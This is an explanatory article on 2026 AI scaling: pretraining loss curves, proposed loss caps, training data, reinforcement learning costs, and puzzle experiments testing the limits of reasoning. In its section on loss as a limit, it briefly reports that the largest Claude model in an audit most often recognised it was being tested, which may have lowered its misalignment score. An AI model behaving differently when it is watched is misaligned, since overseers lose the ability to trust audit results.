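*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan saying that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights, because the companies measure in different units. The shapes are partly similar. Anthropic's loss was flat from June 2024 to February 2025, when talk of a plateau was at its peak, and fell to new lows in 2026, a pattern that an oddity in OpenAI's codebase could not have caused.

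Anthropic's progress sped up much less, however. Its loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, then at a rate of 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, from April to the unreleased November model. The increase is even smaller if only released models are counted. Pretraining was clearly improving at both companies in 2026, but only OpenAI's rate of improvement rose sevenfold.

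### A backlog or a faster pace

The difference between the companies fits an explanation that gw (2026) proposed in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as the result of two years of research. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated in the meantime, and then scaled up in a few steps using chips it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left enough time for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw offers this as the default explanation, without claiming to know that it happened.

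If this is right, the long-run average is a better guide to future progress than the steep line. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the decline should slow towards roughly that rate once the company has used up its backlog.

The alternative is that research itself has sped up, perhaps because AI now does part of it. Pachocki's account gives this only limited support. According to 自由時報, he credits the gains of 2026 mainly to long-running research and computing power, and less to automation. He fears a run of breakthroughs in pretraining from as early as 2027, once AI can do for deep learning what it has begun to do for mathematics.

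The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Pachocki guesses that another set of important abilities will appear when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach that range between February and March 2027 at METR's steep rate, but only between autumn 2027 and early 2028 at the long-run average. A loss still near 0.72 next spring would point to a backlog, but it would also look like a new plateau and would probably prompt more articles claiming that scaling has ended.

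METR found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not accelerate by anywhere near the same multiple as the improvement in OpenAI's loss, 机器之心 reports. Scores had also risen during the earlier years when loss was flat. The steepness of the loss curve is therefore a poor measure of how fast reasoning is improving, whatever made it steeper.

Both companies plotted loss against time rather than compute, so their charts don't test the scaling law. Raschka has asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and another author of the 2020 paper, says that most Claude models released in 2026, including those at the frontier, each took less than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far less. That is under a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the chart Raschka wants would be interesting.

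Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run going above 10^26, although it would still need enormous compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating data. If so, the expert panels that expect compute to hold back scaling may be right about the cost of giant training runs, but that cost may not slow progress much. The 2026 figures would also be weaker evidence than they first appear for simply spending more, because Anthropic's loss fell largely through more efficient use of compute. This is progress in pretraining, but it doesn't show that size alone would have achieved the same.

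### Loss as a limit and as evidence

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to Pachocki's plan to base limits on it. His first reason is that loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

He also expects that a limit would make loss a less reliable measure of capability. Developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers don't pay for low loss. They might change how quickly the learning rate falls towards the end of a run, or add a second training objective, and still get an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing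 a Z, so its log-perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything so blatant. They are less sure about a company that changes its tokenizer or starts training models to predict several tokens at a time, which it might do for good reasons.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which would amplify any flaw in the rewards. His preliminary evidence comes from four recent Claude models that went through the same post-training. Anthropic's automated audit found less misaligned behaviour the larger the base model was, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He concedes that the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could account for some of the improvement.

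This casts little doubt on the figures for past models, because until Pachocki proposed a limit, no developer had a reason to make its loss look bad. But it will matter to anyone looking for a plateau from now on. If developers adopt a limit, loss may stop falling simply because they agreed it should. Anthropic has already announced that it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks for the sake of security and alignment research. A future flat stretch in the curve could come from such a decision, from a company protecting its position under a cap, or from a real technical limit, and readers could not tell which from the loss values alone. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies. That would at least remove the problem of incompatible units.

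### The supply of text

The strongest reason to expect a technical limit is still the one Sutskever gave in December 2024, that there is only one internet. Patel and Han (2026) strengthen this argument in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped only as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 44.

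Developers seem unlikely to be able to repeat those improvements in data. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers had trained programs to pick out the pages that help a model most. Developers can add the rest of the web only once, and there is a limit to how much they can gain by selecting better from a fixed body of text. Patel and Han write that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if generated text doesn't make up the difference, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

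Their experiment may overstate how much data matters in the largest models. Its biggest runs used 10^19 calculations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that McCandlish mentions. A large model has more capacity than a tiny one, so it can take in a lot of bad text and still learn from the rest. Better recipes also made very large training runs possible, which the factor of 3.7 doesn't capture. Earlier designs tended to become unstable or run out of memory as they grew.

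Developers who run short of good text can reuse it or filter less strictly. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over a carefully filtered collection work worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Developers can also train a bigger model on the text they have. Today's frontier models are small for the amount of text they learn from, by a factor of up to 100 compared with the ratio of model size to text that gives the lowest loss for the training compute. Companies keep them small because small models are cheaper to run. A company could therefore relieve some of the shortage by paying more for every answer, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

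Most hopes rest on synthetic data, which is text that models generate to train other models. It works best for mathematics and code, where a developer can keep only the solutions that pass an automatic check. The case is weaker for other subjects, because a model can rearrange what it has read about a war or a marriage and infer consequences that nobody had stated, but it cannot add new observations. The reports about Orion in 2024 had already raised such doubts. Patel and Han say the laboratories obviously use a lot of synthetic data, but did not test how far it can extend a collection of training text.

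The strong version of the shortage claim, that pretraining had nothing left to learn from by the end of 2024, doesn't fit the 2026 curves, because loss later fell at both companies. A shortage doesn't explain the flat years very well either. By the usual outside estimate, GPT-4.5 learned from twice as much text as GPT-4, and its loss fell as expected. The evidence is consistent with a milder version, in which web text no longer supplies most of the improvement and developers have to get it from better algorithms, better data selection and synthetic data. If synthetic data produced much of the improvement in 2026, then pretraining as Sutskever had known it arguably did end.

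OpenAI's test sample consists entirely of code, which makes it difficult to draw further conclusions. Code is the easiest kind of text to generate and check, so loss on it could keep falling long after loss on novels, letters or conversation had stalled for lack of new material. Ivanov's comparison is some evidence against this, since models that predicted code well generally predicted web pages well too, but the agreement was looser for some individual datasets. The loss of the same 13 models on ordinary prose would be more useful for research on language understanding.

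## How much reasoning comes from later training and longer thinking

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, but its models became far better at competition mathematics. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, whose gains pretraining loss does not measure, and from letting models think for longer. Both methods may have ceilings too, regardless of what happens to pretraining.

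### Training on answers that a program can check

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the details of how checked answers train a model. Each of several attempts at a problem, say eight, gets a reward r of 1 if it passes the automatic check and 0 if it fails. An algorithm then works out how each attempt did relative to the others. In GRPO, a widely used method, this relative score is

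A = (r − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. The updated model attempts new problems, and the cycle repeats.

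Nobody grades the individual steps, so a bad step in an attempt that happens to reach the right answer earns the same reward as a good one. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has only an 8 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Models therefore learn mostly from problems they can already solve some of the time.

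The same procedure can also teach a model to write longer solutions. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues analyse this with the simple task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Guessing is right half the time, while counting bit by bit takes a longer solution but is reliable. If counting is rare in the training text, a model that imitates the text will mostly guess. Rewarding correct answers favours counting, so the model does it more often.

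### What longer thinking buys

A chain of thought lets a model build on its earlier steps, and it can also help the model correct its errors. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will finish a 100-step solution without an error only 37 percent of the time. If it corrects half its errors, it will finish with no uncorrected errors 61 percent of the time.

A model can also make many separate attempts at a problem, but then something has to choose between them. If a reliable checker is available, only one attempt needs to be correct. Otherwise, a developer can take the most common answer, which works well when the wrong answers differ from each other but badly when the model keeps making the same mistake.

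Either way, accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the computation. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, finds that 100 times as much test-time compute commonly raises a model's score on a reasoning benchmark from about 20 to 80 percent, though some models gain less on some tests. An early version of o3 gained much less from a similar increase on ARC-AGI-1, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. It scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times the compute, according to a statement by the test's co-founder François Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. The extra compute only halved its errors. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent, so most of the improvement came before the 172-fold increase. However, OpenAI had trained this o3 on the test's public practice set, which makes the comparison with GPT-4o less even.

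### The same loss with a much higher score

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 best separates the effects of pretraining from those of everything after it. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which takes them from Anthropic's response to Pachocki. The scores are on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
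| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses, but their scores are 22 points apart. The gap is slightly smaller on Epoch AI's own index, where GPT-4o scores 128 and o3 scores 147. According to Epoch AI, the best scores of non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year, so either gap equals more than three years of progress at that pace. GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points more. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. The largest gain came with 3.7, the company's first reasoning model.

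In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But the comparison holds only the loss constant, and o3 was also almost a year newer and thought for longer before answering. Ord tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking by comparing Claude 3.6 Sonnet with 3.7, which he thinks Anthropic probably built on the same base. When both wrote equally long answers, 3.7, the reasoning model, was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. The training still mattered because it enabled the model to use the extra length productively.

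Ivanov's study of downloadable, or open-weight, models covers a longer period. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted the formula

score = a + b · (log-perplexity of the base model) + c · (release date)

The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and he corrected the log-perplexity for differences between tokenizers. He estimated the constant c, the yearly improvement among models with equal loss, at 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52 percent, with an interval of 35 to 75, hence his estimate of about half the overall pace.

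The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores, but it is based on only 19 models. Release date stands in for everything besides loss that improved over time, which could include better reinforcement learning, longer thinking, and training on the output of stronger models. Because all 19 were reasoning models, the estimate leaves out the one-off jump between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Ivanov had to omit DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for his machine. Restricting the study to one developer's models could change the result more noticeably, though 52 percent stayed within the margin of error. He doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on loss left their developers with no other way to improve.

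### Whether the base model sets the limit

A higher score could mean that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve new problems, or that it made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues tried to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has made n attempts at a problem and c of them were correct, the estimate for that problem is

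pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose that 2 out of 10 attempts were correct. Pass@1 is then 20 percent. There are 120 ways to choose three of the attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct one, so pass@3 is 53 percent.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k when k is large. On a test with two problems, for example, the base model might solve one in 10 percent of its attempts and the other in 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the easier one 90 percent of the time and the harder one never.

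| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found curves that crossed like this in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and problems that include pictures. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the mathematics benchmark Minerva than its trained version did. On a competition with 30 problems, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had missed only one of them. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model find correct solutions sooner, but that the base model can already reach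 those solutions and so sets the upper limit.

Pachocki similarly thinks that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, a lasting stall in pretraining would eventually stop progress in reasoning too, once developers had got all they could from the last base model.

However, the paper's comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms is less one-sided than its conclusion. The base model and the trained versions roughly tied. With 256 attempts on the benchmark MATH500, the base model solved 96.2 percent of the problems and the trained versions solved between 96.4 and 97.4 percent. On 821 harder problems held out of training, the base model solved 69.1 percent and the trained versions between 67.0 and 69.7 percent. A trained model did clearly worse only when one algorithm ran three times as long, after which it solved 63.9 percent of the harder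 problems. By then the model had been through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Over the last two thirds of that run, its first-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the unseen ones, which looks like overfitting to a small training set. Developers who train on far more problems might not see the same loss.

A model with hundreds of attempts may also reach the right number by bad reasoning. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest competition problems and judged that the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on five out of six. But in one of the two solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning, the model adds four groups of residents and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then later subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the answer is right. The coding results are better evidence, because passing a full set of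 tests by luck is very hard.

Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. Suppose a task requires a model to solve five problems in a row, each as hard as the easier one in the example above. The base model would succeed about once in 100,000 tries, and the trained model 59 percent of the time. At that rate, the base model can't do the task in any practical sense. Long proofs and programs consist of many dependent steps, so making each step more reliable can let a model complete tasks that it previously had almost no chance of completing.

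The limit that Yue and colleagues describe can be raised. When developers trained a small model on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, it beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues blamed the limit on current training methods, which explore too little, and suggested larger training runs and tasks in which a model acts over many turns. Increasing the attempts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies directly to their work and argues that a curriculum, which controls the order in which a model is given problems, can take the model beyond its base. This addresses a weakness in the training procedure, because a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may help it solve a harder one for the first time.

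So the 2025 result comes from small models given small amounts of training. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning mainly made those models more reliable, but weak evidence that the method has a ceiling.

### What each gain costs

Reinforcement learning could keep working and still become too expensive to continue. Ord argued this in November 2025, starting from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in a nearly straight line as compute grows a hundredfold. Accuracy rises from about 20 to 80 percent in the chart for test-time compute, but only from about 33 to 66 percent in the chart for reinforcement learning. A developer therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute to get the same improvement from training. OpenAI's training curves for o1 and o3 together fit this estimate, rising from 26 to 88 percent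 accuracy over a 10,000-fold increase.

| Improvement | Test-time compute | Reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| About the step from o1 to o3 | 3× | 10× |
| From 20% to 80% on a typical reasoning benchmark | 100× | 10,000× |
| A whole GPT generation (100× pretraining) | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

One reason for the difference is that a model learns from every token during pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it gets a single pass-or-fail result after writing thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information for the same computation.

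The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap only because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, reinforcement learning adds 1 percent to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10 percent for o3, so the tenfold increase raises the total cost by about 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought that developers could afford 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning after GPT-5, enough for one or two more jumps in reasoning. A month earlier, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he had allowed for only one. After those jumps, he expected developers to depend mainly on longer thinking, which they have to pay for with every answer.

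Ord's basic point, that each further gain takes many times more compute than the last, is hard to dispute. OpenAI (2025) reported with o3 that reinforcement learning follows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, which is consistent with his point but doesn't establish how much compute each gain takes. The exact multiples are much less certain. The slope for reinforcement learning comes from one company's results on versions of one mathematics competition. Ord's evidence from GPT-5 is partly circular, because he doesn't know how much reinforcement learning it received and infers ten times o3's amount from the pattern he is testing. The million-fold figure also relies on two estimates of how thinking trades off against training, both of which are older than reasoning models and one of which comes from board games.

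The calculation also assumes that methods stay the same. A better curriculum or a better way of scoring attempts could help models learn more from each unit of compute, as better algorithms have done in pretraining. Long thinking can also improve later models, because a developer can let a model work on a problem for hours, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them faster. And the cost of thinking matters less when someone needs an answer only once. A mathematician might pay 100 times more for a proof, but a company that answers a billion routine questions could not pay that much more for each one.

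Ord's conclusion that thinking time was the last form of scaling left depended on pretraining having stalled, an assumption the 2026 loss curves have since undermined. His forecast for reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Ivanov's models were still improving at fixed loss up to July 2026, but he fitted a single straight line to all 18 months, so his result can't show whether the improvement was slowing.

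### Where no program can check the answer

Mathematics and code are unusually well suited to this kind of training because a program can grade millions of attempts and is hard to fool with a persuasive wrong answer. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. It would like more tests from outside programming and mathematics. Scores like those of GPT-4o and o3 may therefore overstate how much reasoning improved in general.

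Some transfer does happen within mathematics. Yue and colleagues trained a model on one set of competition problems, and its first-attempt score on a different set, MATH500, rose from 34.5 to 74.4 percent after 150 training steps. Part of that gain probably comes from better presentation, because base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical answers, and the training teaches them to finish in the form the checker accepts.

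There is less evidence about work that is harder to check. OpenAI says that outside experts found 20 percent fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks, and that o3 did especially well in programming, business consulting and generating creative ideas. Experts also preferred the small reasoning model o4-mini to its predecessor on subjects outside science and mathematics. These results suggest that the gains extend to such work, but they come from the company selling the models, and both comparisons are between reasoning models that also differed in other parts of their training. Factual recall is a clear exception. The small model o3-mini scored poorly on short factual questions because longer thinking cannot recover facts that a model never stored.

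Much of language understanding is hard to check automatically. A program can check whether a model matched a pronoun to the right person, but not whether its account of a family quarrel was fair to both sides. Human raters or other models can judge such tasks, but they are slower or easier to fool than a program. A stronger test of transfer would have two models with equal loss, such as GPT-4o and o3, interpret difficult texts, and have readers grade the interpretations without knowing which model wrote which.

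## What controlled puzzle experiments show about the limits of reasoning

Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to finding a ceiling, because hard questions differ from easy ones in many ways and either kind may have appeared in a model's training data. For example, human contestants did better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, but AI models did worse, possibly because the 2024 questions had leaked into their training data. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) therefore tested models on puzzles that can be made larger one step at a time without changing the rules. The paper, released by Apple researchers in June 2025, was soon often cited as evidence by people who thought reasoning models had hit a limit.

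### Four puzzles and three ranges of difficulty

In the Tower of Hanoi, the best known of the four puzzles, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on another peg by moving one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap ends of a row that has one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

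The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini and a small model distilled from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at every size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program then checked each attempt by replaying its moves. A single illegal move failed the attempt, but solutions did not have to be the shortest possible.

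On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead, even when the ordinary models made enough extra attempts to use the same amount of compute. This counts somewhat against the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model faster at finding answers its base model would have found anyway. On the largest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, which happened at around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi.

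The models thought longer as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which they began to fail. There they thought less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. When the prompt included a solution algorithm for two of the puzzles, the models still failed at about the same sizes. This is striking for the Tower of Hanoi, because the algorithm was a complete recipe. It is less striking for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm in the paper's appendix tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends, so a model that followed it still had to search for the solution.

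Marcus treated the results as decisive in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He pointed out that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957 and that first-semester students still do so routinely. He admitted that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, but answered that people invented computers to do that kind of long, tedious work for them.

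### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month with three main objections, in a paper that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. The first was that long solutions don't fit within the models' token limit. At about ten tokens per move, 12 discs need 41,000 tokens and 13 discs need 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Apple's team partly accepted this and dropped everything above 12 discs from a revised version. But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He thinks models choose to stop early, and cites one that wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This can't fully explain the collapse either, because with ten discs the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so of 1,023,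 so the models were making mistakes and not just abbreviating a correct list.

His second objection was right. If the boat holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple's team had marked models as failing those puzzles. The revised paper keeps only the smaller puzzles. The models still do poorly after this correction, because most had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

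Lawsen's third objection was to the form of the answer. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a firm figure. Apple's team replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one would show little about whether a model can work through a problem. That is fair, but listing 32,767 moves is also an odd test, because the reasoning it requires is clerical. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, objects that the puzzles mostly test whether a model can follow an algorithm like a computer, which is different from what mathematics problems require.

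### How a small error rate produces a collapse

Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a perfect run is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of moves. With 10 discs, which take 1,023 moves, that is about 36 percent. With 12 discs, which take 4,095 moves, it is under 2 percent. A chart of accuracy against the number of discs would therefore show a steep drop, even though the model is as reliable at move 4,000 as at move 1.

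| Discs | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Perfect runs at 99.9% per move | Perfect runs at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% | about 0% |

The last column uses the per-move reliability that would produce R1's actual score of 18.2 percent with eight discs. At that reliability, the predicted score with nine discs, where R1 collapsed, is about 3 percent. A constant error rate of two thirds of a percent per move is therefore enough to explain the collapse, at least roughly.

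A constant error rate per move doesn't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. The model was nearly perfect with five discs and close to zero with eight. If "nearly perfect" means 95 percent, a constant rate would still give it 66 percent with eight discs, so its mistakes must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. The position of the first mistake also suggests this. Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Individual runs would vary a lot even at a constant rate, but a constant rate wouldn't make errors tend to come sooner with more discs.

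The River Crossing results are even further from the calculation. A model that got each move right 99.9 percent of the time would complete the 11 crossings for three pairs 99 percent of the time, yet Claude typically went wrong around the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing. Lawsen argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi. Both may be true, but neither a constant error rate nor a shortage of examples explains why models produce less reasoning on the puzzles they fail. *Lost in Context* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi to study one possible cause, "context anxiety", which is a change in models' behaviour under the stress of long contexts.

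Apple's team tested whether chance caused the failures. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so the researchers made R1 always pick the most probable one. R1 then collapsed at eight discs instead of nine. This rules out random choice as the cause, but not a small error rate, because the most probable move can also be wrong.

### Removing one difficulty at a time

The best way to settle such questions is to remove one possible cause of failure and see whether the model still fails. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) shortened the answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 discs, the model still had trouble at around eight discs, so the output limit was at most part of the problem. However,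 the total number of moves was unchanged, so small errors could still add up.

When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle with only four discs. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

The same researchers reran River Crossing with only solvable puzzles, and Gemini solved it for up to 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. These large puzzles are long but simple, because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and repeating this for 197 crossings never leaves an actor without an agent. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few routes work. Gemini also had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, although most of the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. The objection about impossible puzzles was therefore correct, and at least part of the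 failure on the solvable ones was specific to particular models.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. The game blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the models did not have to remember where the discs were. They could also see all their earlier moves. Both models failed with fewer discs than when they had to write out the whole solution at once. They often got stuck in loops, and with eight discs a model that returned to an earlier position repeated what it had done there about 40 percent of the time.

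Accumulated mistakes can't explain this, because a player can undo any wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi. The models seem to have had no plan, or to have been unable to resume one partway through. But the evidence is thin, because Su and colleagues didn't repeat their trials. They also tested only the ordinary versions of the two models in the interactive game, so the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning models.

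Two experimental designs separate the possible causes more finely. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and makes them write the resulting position after every move. This helps show whether a model chose the wrong move or recorded the result of a move incorrectly. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asks for just the first 30 moves with 10 discs, which keeps the answer short while the puzzle stays large. The prompt explains how to use a move's number in binary to find which disc moves. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary. Its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The discs have scrambled labels, which makes it harder to recite a solution from memory.

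### Longer procedures and a wider range of puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi is a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning in general. In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They gave a model a problem and an input and asked for the answer, not a program. To measure difficulty, they ran a correct program on the same input and counted the lines it executed, so a three-line loop that repeats ten times counts as 30 lines.

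| Level | Median lines executed | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,197 | 84.2% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 30,683 | 48.3% | 36.6% | 29.1% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 183,628 | 27.8% | 22.4% | 17.6% | 4.3% |

Across the 14 models tested, accuracy fell by a roughly equal amount for every tenfold increase in steps, a much more gradual decline than a constant error rate per step would produce. At a constant rate, GPT-5's 84 percent at the first level would imply about 1 percent at the second and almost zero at the third. Models must be correcting mistakes or finding shorter routes, although a mixture of easy and hard problems would also flatten the curve. Shorter routes certainly play a part, because at the researchers' estimate of ten tokens per line, the median third-level problem would take 1.8 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 could write. Finding a shorter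 route is arguably better reasoning than working through every step.

The third-level scores are also low by design, because Ding and colleagues threw out any problem on which GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 got all five third-level samples right. This removed problems that models could guess, but also some of the problems those two models were best at. As a rough comparison, seven computer science students answered 75 percent of 20 first-level questions correctly. More thinking helped GPT-5 somewhat, raising its third-level score to 33.6 percent, while a longer context window did not help the small model Qwen3-8B.

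The study's most useful evidence about why models fail comes from a simple exercise in which the open model QwQ had to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. It failed completely once the list reached 1,000 numbers. It correctly calculated which number it needed, but then failed to detect that the number had already appeared, or gave the wrong position for it. Models can usually find an item in a long text when that is their only task, so the difficulty seems to come from searching repeatedly while keeping track of everything else.

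*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reused three of Apple's four puzzles, leaving out Blocks World, and added six others, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. Each puzzle had five or six levels. Averaged across all puzzles and levels, GPT-5 Pro passed about 80 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro over 70 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, typically broke down between the first and third levels on the harder kinds of puzzle, while GPT-5 Pro reached the fifth or sixth on most.

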